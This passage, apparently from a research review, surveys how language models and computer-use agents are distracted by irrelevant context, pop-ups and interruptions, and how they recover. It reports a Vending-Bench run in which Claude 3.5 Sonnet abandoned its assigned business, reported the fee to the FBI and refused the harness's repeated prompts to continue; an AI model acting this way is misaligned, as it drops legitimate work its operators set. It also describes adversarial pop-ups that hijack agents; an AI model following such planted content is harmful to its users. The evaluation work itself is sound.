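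These findings are compatible with those on counting. GPT-5.4's questions required calculations, and the first increase in effort let it do them correctly. Claude didn't need longer reasoning for the counting questions, and each extra paragraph gave it another opportunity to use the irrelevant probabilities. The distractors also differed, since pseudo-words, unlike probabilities, can't be used in a calculation. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that length itself doesn't improve reasoning. Extra computation works best when it produces varied, relevant attempts and there is a reliable way to choose between them.

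A model that thinks can also be more accurate overall yet lose more accuracy to distraction. In Rodionov and colleagues' tests, adding Shakespeare's plays as irrelevant context lowered the mathematics score of Olmo-3-7B-Think from 95.2% to 93.2%, and that of the version without a thinking mode from 91.2% to 89.8%. The difference between these losses is too small to mean much, but the effect clearly persisted with thinking. In Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, the losses were mainly on medium and hard problems, where reasoning matters most.

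### Thinking about stray instructions

On DistractionIF, Su and colleagues found that thinking lowered the pass rates of Qwen3's dense models, which have up to about 32 billion parameters and use all of them for every token. Thinking raised the pass rates of all three mixture-of-experts models, which have 30 billion, 80 billion and 235 billion parameters in total but use only some of them for each token.

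Su and colleagues suggest that thinking draws a weaker model's attention to the notes, while a sufficiently capable model can use thinking to work out that the notes aren't meant for it. They acknowledge they can't separate the effects of size and architecture, because Qwen3 has no dense models as large as its biggest mixture-of-experts ones. But total size can't be the whole explanation, because thinking still helped the smallest mixture-of-experts model, which is slightly smaller than the 32B dense model and uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. The cause could be the architecture or some difference in training.

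Nobody appears to have published results for the frontier models of 2026 on the counting questions. The strongest models Gema and colleagues tested were Claude Opus 4 and o3, both long since superseded. The closest newer evidence is Zhang and colleagues' work on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but it used pseudo-words, which give a model much less to reason about than the probabilities and code in the counting questions. We don't yet know whether reasoning still leads current models away from an obvious answer, but this would be easy to test because the original questions are public.

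## How are agents pulled off task by pop-ups and other interface events?

Pop-ups, notifications, crashes and stray clicks lowered every agent's average success rate in the main tests. But an agent may have failed while still working on the user's task, because it found no way past the obstacle or got past it too late.

### What an agent sees and does

At each step, a computer-use agent receives a new screenshot, often with text such as the page's underlying code or a list of its buttons. Depending on the harness, the model clicks by giving screen coordinates or by choosing from numbered buttons and links.

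A pop-up can interfere with an agent's perception by covering or moving the button the agent needs, and with its choice of action by adding competing buttons, such as "See hotel deals". It can also interfere with the agent's memory of the goal. Long after the pop-up closes, it may still be in the context, where it can compete with the user's request or leave the agent with an outdated idea of what is on the screen.

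An agent booking a Friday train could fail in three ways when a pop-up appears. It is blocked if the pop-up demands a password it doesn't have. It is delayed if it closes the pop-up but runs out of steps before paying. It adopts another goal if it starts comparing hotels. A test that checks only for a booking scores all three runs zero, even though only the agent comparing hotels has abandoned its original goal.

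### Screens with something else to click

Ma and colleagues tested ten models on non-malicious distractions in 2024 and published the results at a conference in 2025. They gave each model 1,198 screenshots of four kinds and asked for the next action on each. The table shows the percentage of cases in which two of the stronger models acted correctly and the percentage in which they followed the distraction. Most of their other answers were actions that the screen didn't offer.

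| Kind of screen | Screenshots | Distraction | GPT-4o correct | GPT-4o distracted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop home page | 662 | Pop-up suggesting another action | 86.6 | 6.5 | 77.3 | 11.9 |
| Search results | 250 | Invented result among real ones | 94.0 | 2.4 | 93.6 | 3.6 |
| Product recommendations | 176 | Invented product among real ones | 92.1 | 8.0 | 78.4 | 21.6 |
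| Chat window | 110 | Messages explaining how to do something else | 24.6 | 19.1 | 22.7 | 20.0 |

Weaker models did much worse. GLM-4v, for example, followed the pop-up 59% of the time. Scores on chat windows were low mainly because more than half of both models' answers named a control that wasn't on the screen, which is a different problem from distraction. Some of the other errors are distraction only in a loose sense, because an agent that picks an invented product may have taken it for a good match.

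To test whether perception was the main difficulty, Ma and colleagues gave the models a written list of the available actions. Nine of the ten then followed pop-ups more often. GPT-4o's rate rose from 6.5% to 26.0%, and its share of correct actions fell from 86.6% to 73.0%. GPT-4o had seldom named an invalid action on these screens, so the list must have changed its choices as well as its perception. This may be because the list puts the pop-up's button alongside the other actions, without the visual cues that mark it as an interruption. In NoisyBench, tools also lowered scores when a distractor was present.

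*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) found that agents clicked deliberately designed pop-ups 86% of the time on average, and that asking them to ignore the pop-ups did not help.

### Whole tasks with disturbances

In September 2026, Wu and colleagues tested much stronger models on whole tasks using RealGUINoise, which has 172 web tasks on saved copies of sites such as Google, Amazon and the BBC, and 35 phone tasks in five Android apps. The paper reports 42 types of disturbance in total but describes 39 for the web and seven for phones, so some presumably overlap. Seven frameworks attempted the tasks, five for web and desktop and two for phones. Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the other six ran on GPT-5.5.

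Each agent tried each task three times with the disturbance and three times without. The score, Pass@3, counts a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeds. Disturbances lowered Pass@3 for all seven agents, with relative drops ranging from 13.8% for OpenManus to 78.6% for AppAgent.

Pass@3 counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so it can fall much less than the success rate on a single attempt. If disturbances cut an agent's chance of success on every attempt from 80% to 50%, its Pass@3 would fall only from 99% to 88%.

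Timing disturbances, such as incoming calls and delayed loading, reduced Pass@3 the most, by 35.3% in relative terms. Misleading or contradictory content reduced it by 26.7%, controls that respond in unexpected ways by 23.1%, and changes in the page's appearance by 16.0%. The last group includes small fonts and tight line spacing as well as cookie banners, autoplaying videos and full-screen promotions, so the 16.0% figure doesn't isolate the effect of pop-ups.

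The results vary even more between individual types of disturbance. A blurred grey page barely affected the agents' success rates, while incoming calls, phone notifications and a second web page embedded in the first reduced them to zero. These extremes come from very little data. If the 35 phone tasks are spread evenly over the seven phone disturbances, each disturbance covers five tasks. Both phone agents solved 40% of their tasks undisturbed, so a 100% fall would mean that each agent failed about two tasks it could otherwise solve.

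### Ten steps, and one model in six harnesses

RealGUINoise stops every run after ten steps, which can turn a delay into a failure. An agent that needs eight steps on a clean page will fail if a pop-up takes three more, even if it closes the pop-up and returns to the task. Wu and colleagues justify the limit by noting that human testers finished all the tasks in a pilot study within ten steps. This shows that the tasks were possible within the limit, but not that the agents had steps to spare. The researchers report no runs with a higher limit, so it is unknown how many of the failures were only delays.

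Agents could take detours and still succeed. Self-Operating Computer solved the most tasks under disturbance, even though its path changed the most, by 1.34 edits per step of the undisturbed run. AppAgent solved the fewest tasks and its path changed the least, which Wu and colleagues suggest is because it often gave up early, leaving few steps in which differences could be counted.

Six of the seven frameworks used the same model, so comparing those six shows how much the harness matters. The table gives each framework's relative drop in Pass@3 under visual disturbances.

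| Framework | What the model receives | How it picks a target | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Text from tools | Tool command | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | Position on screen | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | Position on screen | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E (phone) | Screenshot, recognized text and icons | Position on screen | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Labelled screenshot, text of elements | Listed element | 20.0% |
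| Browser-Use | Screenshot, page structure | Listed element | 41.4% |
| AppAgent (phone) | Labelled screenshot, list of elements | Listed element | 62.5% |

Agents that chose a position on the screen lost less performance than agents that chose from a list of elements. This may be because a list can stop matching the screen when a disturbance covers or moves part of the page. As expected, changes in appearance barely affected OpenManus, which received no screenshots.

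The harness clearly affects how many tasks GPT-5.5 completes, but the evidence that it affects distraction is weaker. Wu and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory because the frameworks differ in many ways at once. The phone percentages could reflect only a few successes, since they would match a fall from eight to seven for Mobile-Agent-E and from eight to three for AppAgent. Differences in starting scores also explain part of the spread in the overall relative falls, as with WebVoyager and Self-Operating Computer. The best evidence that the harness affects distraction is the gap between Browser-Use and Self-Operating Computer in the table.

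### Which disturbances hurt most on a desktop

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied nine disturbances to each of the 369 desktop computer tasks in OSWorld, a standard benchmark. The table shows success rates, in percent, for two UI-TARS models, which are trained to operate screens, and one general model.

| Condition | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
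| Undisturbed | 24.2 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| Pop-ups | 10.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| Login demanded | 10.5 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Changed screen resolution | 11.7 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
| Several overlapping apps | 19.3 | 18.9 | 5.8 |
| Window minimized | 20.8 | 15.2 | 8.3 |
| No network | 22.0 | 19.8 | 7.5 |
| Stray click | 22.5 | 14.4 | 7.5 |
| Subtitles on screen | 22.8 | 19.3 | 10.3 |
| Marks on screen | 23.3 | 20.4 | 9.5 |

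Pop-ups, login demands and changes of resolution hurt the performance of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best of the nine existing models, the most. A login demand blocks the agent, which doesn't have the password. Sun and colleagues built an improved agent that scored 20.2% with login demands, but it inspects the screen before starting and can request a fresh environment, which removes the login demand instead of getting past it. A changed resolution affects perception, so an agent may choose the right button but click beside it.

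Pop-ups are closer to real distraction. UI-TARS-1.5-7B sometimes clicked on one even when the button it needed was in full view. Stray clicks and minimized windows, which simulate a user's accidental touch or another outside event, could also pull it off task. In one run, the agent was creating a Python file when a stray click opened the Help menu, and it turned to the menu instead of the file. In another case, a window disappeared and the agent concluded that its own last action had closed it.

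These examples show that an agent can mistake an outside event for part of its task, but Sun and colleagues don't count how often this happens. Stray clicks lowered UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score by 1.7 points and UI-TARS-72B-DPO's by 7.9. The second model is about ten times larger but comes from an earlier release.

The low scores make the relative drops unreliable. GPT-4o solved about 20 of 369 tasks (5.4%) undisturbed and about five (1.4%) with pop-ups. Newer models do far better on OSWorld, so the ranking of disturbances may be different for them. The step limit is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 15 in one place and ten in another.

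### Dismissing an interruption and coming back from one

Agents can usually close a pop-up easily but find it much harder to return from wherever it leads. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested both in *D-GARA*. They wrote 152 tasks in eight Android phone apps and interrupted them with low-battery and network warnings, permission requests, update prompts and crashes. The agent's response determines what happens next. If a map app asks for the user's location, for example, accepting opens the phone's settings and refusing closes the app. An agent passes if the screen ends in the correct state, even if it took a detour.

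Success rates fell by an average of 17.5 percentage points across five models. Chen and colleagues also report the share of tasks solved without an interruption that each model solved again with one. This share was 67% for GPT-4o, but converting the percentages back into numbers of tasks gives a different picture from the one-third loss it suggests.

| Model | Solved undisturbed | Solved with interruption | Lost | Gained |
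|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 104 | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 105 | 92 | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 70 | 49 | 14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 | 60 | 40 | 23 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 | 41 | 55 | 5 |

With interruptions, GPT-4o failed 35 tasks that it had solved without them and solved 22 that it had failed. An interruption such as a low-battery warning seldom makes a task easier, so most of the gains, and many of the losses, must come from ordinary variation between runs. The net loss of 13 tasks is therefore a better estimate of the harm than the 35 new failures. AgentCPM-GUI-8B, a small model trained for phones, lost 55 tasks and gained only five, so chance explains little of its decline.

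The agents often avoided interruptions by choosing "Close", so Chen and colleagues removed that option from some prompts and left only a button such as "Install Now". The agent then had to go through the installation and find its way back. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still solved 96% of its previously solved tasks when it could dismiss the prompt, but only 41% when it couldn't. For AgentCPM-GUI-8B, the figures were 82% and 9%. The two conditions may not have used the same tasks, since the percentages fit small groups of unequal size (25 of 26 and 26 of 63 for Qwen), but the gap is too large to ignore. A test like Ma and colleagues', which treats dismissing a pop-up as the whole problem, can therefore make an agent look more robust than it is.

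An agent can still fail after returning to the right screen. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o had typed a search term into an app when the app crashed. It recognized the crash, reopened the app and went back to the search page. It then pressed the search button without retyping the term, although the box now held a keyword that the app recommended. GPT-4o had the right goal throughout, but it failed because it relied on the record in its context of having already entered the term instead of on the current screen.

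Some of these problems may be easier to fix than others. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) reports that training against traps largely solved those that take a single step to escape, but did not solve deeper ones, such as a deadlock in which the app can't move on.

### Clutter that belongs on the screen

An interface can also mislead an agent without interrupting it. Most apps fill their screens with personalized content, such as past orders, recommended posts and unread chats, and most of it is irrelevant to any given request. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) gives an example from recorded phone use in which a user asks about the delivery of an order, and the agent taps the shop's name instead of the "Track package" button beside it.

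Park and colleagues built versions of the same apps for different users and gave six agents the same kinds of task in each. They divided the tasks into smaller goals and compared screens that vary by user with screens that are the same for everyone. The agents achieved 7 to 15 percentage points fewer goals on the screens that vary by user, and when they failed there, they had often selected the wrong item. They completed about half of all tasks, but succeeded for every user on only 17% to 26% of task types.

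Irrelevant content is only one possible reason for the gap. On a personal screen, the agent often has to find one post or product in a list, while on a shared screen it may have to press a menu button. Finding one item among many would be harder even if all the other items were equally familiar. A stricter test would keep the target and its position fixed and vary only what surrounds it.

### How often does an agent adopt another goal?

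None of these studies counts the runs in which an agent dropped the user's task for another one. RealGUINoise's safety score, the share of runs without an unsafe action or result, seems closest. Disturbances lowered it from 98.6% to 78.6% for Claude Computer Use and from 100% to 54.3% for AppAgent. But some disturbances send the agent to a page that reads "You are hijacked!", which represents a harmful outcome, and the agent can land there while still trying to do what the user asked.

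Two runs that Wu and colleagues describe in detail show how deceptive interface elements can divert agents. In one, the agent had to look up a number of calories. It typed the question into a fake search box and pressed Enter, but nothing happened. It then clicked the search icon, which led to the hijack page. It went back, but finished without an answer. In the other, a deceptive banner on a shopping site led the agent to the same kind of page. The agent tried to find the product in the page's source code, then returned to the normal search and ran out of steps. Both agents pursued the user's goal throughout, but the fake search box misled one about how to reach it and the banner delayed the other.

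Ma and colleagues count actions that serve the distractor, and GPT-4o chose such an action on 6.5% of the pop-up screens. Their test can't show whether the model would then have continued with the pop-up's offer. Tapping "Install Now" may also be an agent's only way back to its task, as in Chen and colleagues' single-button prompts.

The clearest cases of agents adopting a goal other than the user's are Chung and colleagues' web agents, many of which carried on with the last unrelated task in their history, without any pop-up. That history held many steps of work towards the unrelated task, while a pop-up suggests a different goal in only a line or two of text. An agent's own history may therefore distract it from the user's request more than anything that appears on the screen, though no study has compared the two directly.

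## Once off course, do models and agents get back?

An agent that sometimes leaves its task can still be dependable if it returns quickly and does no lasting harm. Suppose an agent has a probability d of going off course at each step and never returns once it does. Its chance of still being on task after n steps is (1 − d)ⁿ. With d = 0.01 and n = 100, that is about 37%.

Now suppose that an agent that is off course has a probability r of returning at each step. Over a long run, departures and returns balance. If p is the share of steps spent on task, then

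p × d = (1 − p) × r, so p = r / (r + d)

With d = 0.01 and r = 0.5, the agent is on task 98% of the time.

| Chance of leaving the task, per step | Chance of returning, per step | On task at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 37% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 61% |
| 1% | 1% | 57% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% | 98% |

Here, a one-in-ten chance of returning at each step helps more than halving the rate of derailment, so recovery can matter more than resistance. But an agent that is on task at step 100 may still run out of time. With r = 0.1, a detour lasts ten steps on average, which is enough to use up the whole allowance in RealGUINoise. Recovery also can't undo permanent harm, such as paying for a nonrefundable hotel room. If one derailment in ten does such harm, nearly 10% of 100-step runs will include some, however quickly the agent returns.

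Many forecasts about long tasks leave recovery out. Sinha and colleagues give a formula for the number of steps H at which a model's success rate falls to s, if p is now its accuracy per step:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 138-step task, so small gains in accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. This calculation, which Sinha and colleagues present only as an illustration, assumes that one error ruins the task and that errors don't affect each other.

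### Irrelevant thoughts in a model's own reasoning

Models can often recognise an irrelevant train of thought but still fail to abandon it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities in five DeepSeek R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The 2,064 questions came from tests of mathematics (AIME 24 and MATH-500), science (ARC Challenge and GPQA-Diamond) and programming (HumanEval).

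They prepared four kinds of unhelpful thought. If the problem is to evaluate a polynomial at 8, an uninformative thought is rambling text that doesn't mention the problem, and an irrelevant thought is an answer to a question about photosynthesis. A misdirecting thought is a solution for a similar polynomial at 6, and an incorrect thought is an attempt at the right problem that ends in the wrong answer.

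Yang and colleagues showed the models a question and a thought and asked whether the thought was helpful. The large models identified irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly, but all the models had trouble with incorrect ones. The prompt specified what fault to look for, such as whether the thought solved a different question, so the task was easier than noticing the fault unprompted.

The researchers then put the same thoughts at the start of the models' reasoning, as if the models had written them, and let the models continue. Accuracy fell with every kind of thought, in the worst case by 92% of its original value.

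Larger models did worse than smaller ones when the inserted text was only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought. The smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and two other families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, showed a similar pattern. The difference between sizes shrank with longer excerpts and disappeared with complete thoughts. Larger models tended more strongly to continue in line with the inserted text. An unfinished thought leaves more to continue, which may be why size mattered most with short excerpts.

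Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's successes and 30 of its failures with short irrelevant thoughts inserted. In 16 of the successes, the model detected during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only when writing its final response, and in five it got the answer by luck. In 28 of the failures, it continued in the style of the inserted thought. In 29 of the failures, it stopped at least once to check its work, but only its work on the wrong question.

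Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted thought raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for incorrect thoughts and complete misdirecting ones. The models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy with these thoughts. The gain was only 2 to 13 points for the other kinds, including irrelevant thoughts. Telling the models in the prompt to look for mistakes and correct them had almost no effect.

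These results may not apply to frontier models. Yang and colleagues couldn't run the test on OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the developers of those models don't give users access to the models' reasoning. Of the models they did test, the R1-Distill models learned to reason by imitating a larger model and the s1.1 models learned from examples of reasoning, although EXAONE Deep's developers used reinforcement learning. The insertion is also artificial, because a model working on a polynomial would rarely start thinking about photosynthesis on its own.

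### Mistakes from earlier turns

In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, larger models coped better with long histories but not with the wrong totals that the researchers had put in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose. For these models, d isn't constant, because each error makes the next more likely. Models that reason afresh at each turn seem less affected by earlier mistakes.

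Qwen3 models with thinking switched on didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations of the text. They also suggest that each turn started afresh because the context no longer contained the reasoning from earlier turns. For models without thinking, deleting earlier turns helped, but asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

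This is closer to resistance than to recovery, because the thinking models avoided new errors but didn't have to correct old ones. Yang and colleagues' models also reasoned before answering, but the unhelpful text was inside their reasoning, so they couldn't start reasoning without it.

Thinking models can also complete many steps without an uncorrected error. When Sinha and colleagues put all the additions in a single turn, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without any self-correction, GPT-5's result would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. However, the task is very simple and involves only addition.

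### Wrong turns in conversation

A model's early guesses in a conversation can mislead it even when everything the user writes is relevant. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on a house, then gives the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value in later messages. If the model answers early by guessing the missing facts, its wrong answer is already in the context when the user provides the real figures.

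Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks in more than 200,000 conversations. When the instruction came in pieces over several messages, models lost on average 39% of the score they achieved with the complete instruction. As a control, the researchers also gave models all the pieces in one message, and the models kept 95% of their original score, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores.

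| Task | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Choosing software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captioning tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarizing documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The scoring was generous, since a model could answer after every message and only its best answer counted.

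Most of the loss in performance came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. They call the 90th percentile of the scores aptitude, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles unreliability. A model that solves a problem in seven runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. Spreading the instruction over several turns lowered aptitude by 16% on average but more than doubled unreliability. Models could therefore still do most of the tasks, but their success depended on how the conversation went.

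In a smaller experiment, splitting an instruction across two turns was enough to make GPT-4o less reliable. Its unreliability rose from 19 points with the complete instruction to 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the other models. They wrote longer responses, which tended to contain more assumptions.

The strongest evidence that models fail to recover comes from a version of the experiment in which a final message told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and restated every requirement. Scores improved but stayed below those the model got when it received all the requirements in a single message. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining loss must have come from the earlier conversation. Laban and colleagues found that models relied too much on their own earlier attempts and kept adding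 to them, so their answers grew longer.

Laban's team repeated the experiment in 2026 with models from GPT-5 onwards, and the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The newer models included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, according to Provenance Brief's summary of the article, also titled *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026).

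The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The original 39% loss was measured against performance with the complete instruction, while The Decoder describes the new loss as measured against performance with all the pieces in one message. Against that second baseline, the original loss would have been about 36%. Some newer models also still do badly. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7% to 48.5% in a similar test, a relative drop of 48%.

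That paper blames misunderstandings about what the user wants, which training seems able to reduce at least partly. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in these conversations from 44.7% to 71.7%.

### More steps or a longer context?

A longer task has more steps and a longer context, so either could cause an agent to fail. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the two effects by testing nine models. In three kinds of task, the model received a sequence of operations, such as changes to account balances or edits to a short piece of text. In the fourth, the agent followed a hidden chain, inspecting each link to find the next. The table shows how often five of the models completed chains of different lengths.

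| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

The percentages are consistent with 15 attempts per entry, so Qwen2.5-7B's improvement from 4 to 16 steps could be due to chance. The models are old or small by 2026 standards, and none is a frontier reasoning model, so the collapse within 16 steps is weak evidence about current agents.

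Across long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered from an error. This is partly due to the tasks, since a wrong edit spoils every later version of the text unless the agent redoes it. Mittal also notes that the intermediate steps of a failing run show no obvious sign of trouble, so an agent would have had little reason to redo an edit.

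To separate steps from length, Mittal gave models the same sequences of operations in three ways:

- one operation per turn, with the full history in the context
- one operation per turn, with a shortened history and a record of the current state
- all operations in a single message

Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and about 50% with the shortened history. When everything was in one message, the score started lower but declined at about the same rate as with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, not the length of the context, and warns against trimming an agent's history to save money.

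The warning is reasonable, but the conclusion about length goes too far. Trimming shortened the context but also removed some of the agent's earlier work, so the steeper decline may mean only that losing this work hurt more than the shorter context helped. Testing length by itself requires adding text while keeping the steps the same. When Chung and colleagues inserted unrelated tasks into web agents' histories, success fell sharply, but the agents also had to find their way back to the right site.

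Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns helped, which seems to contradict Mittal's result. The results probably differ because the deleted text contained different things. Deleting a history full of wrong totals stops those errors from influencing later answers, but an agent needs the working behind a current balance.

Mittal reports an average reliability per step of 0.61 and projects success rates of 42% at 8 steps and 24% at 100. An agent with a reliability of 0.61 at every step would finish only about 2% of 8-step tasks (0.61⁸) and practically no 100-step tasks, so the projections must average separate curves for each model and task. If half the cases had a reliability of 1 and half had 0.2, the average reliability would be 0.6, but the average success rate at 100 steps would be 50%, because the perfect cases would always succeed. The projected 24% probably means that some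 combinations of model and task were almost perfect and the rest almost always failed, rather than that a typical agent would finish a quarter of its 100-step tasks.

Mittal also writes that eventual collapse is a mathematical certainty because no model was perfectly reliable at each step. That follows only if errors are never corrected. In the calculation at the start of this section, an agent that fails at 1% of steps can stay on task indefinitely if it recovers.

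### Long derailments in a simulated business

Some agents have stayed off course for hundreds of steps after a minor misunderstanding. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and set prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and used about 25 million tokens, but at each step the agent received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. It also had tools for keeping notes.

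Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Every model had at least one run that went badly wrong.

The trouble usually began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. This caused an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but many agents began looking for someone to fix it.

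In one such run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, which the simulation didn't allow. When the daily fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report the charge as a crime. The harness repeatedly prompted it to continue its mission, but it replied that the business no longer existed, and it was still off course when the run ended more than 700 messages later. In another run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its actions in words instead of using its tools.

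Agents did occasionally recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it reread an old email, noticed the date and realized that it had tried to stock the machine before its goods arrived. It then stocked the machine and made some sales. In the earlier calculation, this corresponds to an r above zero but far too low to be useful.

A full context doesn't seem to explain these failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales on average 51 days after its 30,000-token history had filled up. Across nine models, the day sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day the history filled up. Nine averages are too few to rule out a link, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a longer history. But what the history contained may have mattered more than its length. After hundreds of messages about a failed business, most of the text Claude received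 was its own account of the failure.

Later models have done much better in a harder version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the average final balance over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that GPT-5.2 finished with $3,591, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,017. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a version with competing machines. The competition means this figure can't be compared directly with the others.

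Agents that stopped trading after a few weeks couldn't have earned such sums, so at least some runs must have stayed on course for much of the year. We can't tell from the balances whether the newer models derail less often or recover faster. The average over five runs could also be high even if one of them failed completely.

### Taking over a failed attempt

Recovery-Bench tests recovery directly by starting agents in the middle of a failure. Letta, a company that sells software for managing agents' memory, describes the method in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025). GPT-4o-mini first attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Letta kept the failed attempts and had stronger models take over, with the files as GPT-4o-mini had left them.

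Five models averaged 26.3% on the original tasks but only 11.2% when they took over a failed attempt, a relative drop of 57%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best original score, 34.8%, but ranked third at recovery, while GPT-5 ranked first at recovery despite an original score of only 20.2%. Skill at doing a task and skill at recovering from a failed attempt therefore seem to be partly separate, though five models are too few to show how separate.

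Letta also varied what the new agent knew about the failed attempt. The altered files alone lowered scores, adding a summary of the earlier actions lowered them further, and adding the complete record lowered them most. A different, much weaker model had made the mistakes, so the test doesn't show how well an agent recovers from its own. Letta sells memory management and so has a commercial interest in this ranking, but the ranking fits Sinha and colleagues' findings about errors in the history.

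### Frontier agents in 2026

By 2026, frontier agents often recovered from errors that produced a clear signal. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) examines about 4,000 errors by eight models in 1,805 attempts at coding tasks. Successful attempts still averaged 2.09 errors, compared with 2.71 in failed ones, but agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in successful attempts and 73.5% of those in failed ones. Some of the gap in recovery rates is inevitable because an unfixed error can itself cause an attempt to fail.

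Multiplying each model's errors per task by the share it didn't recover from gives the number of errors left uncorrected.

| Model | Errors per task | Recovered | Uncorrected errors per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.09 | 87.0% | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 3.04 | 83.5% | 0.50 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2.97 | 70.2% | 0.89 |

Recovery accounts for more of the difference between Nemotron and Claude than the number of errors does, as the opening calculation suggests it can. If Nemotron made as few errors as Claude but recovered at its own rate, it would leave 0.62 errors uncorrected per task. If it made its usual number of errors but recovered as well as Claude, it would leave 0.39.

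A language model labelled the errors, and the labels are rough. Snorkel AI reports that 42% of Nemotron's errors were fatal and that Nemotron recovered from 70% of all its errors, so some errors must have been counted as both fatal and recovered.

Recovery depended heavily on the type of error. Agents recovered from 96% of errors in which they lacked permission to run a file, since the problem is clear from the error message and the fix is well known. They recovered from only 35% of network errors, which they often had no way to fix. These results show that current agents can return to a task when they get an error message, although none of these errors is distraction in the strict sense.

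*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) similarly reports that frontier agents controlling robots directly often corrected failed actions and went on to complete the task. Only 0.2% of failed actions contradicted the agent's stated intention, for example by picking up a different object from the one it had named. This measure can't detect cases where the stated intention had itself drifted from the task.

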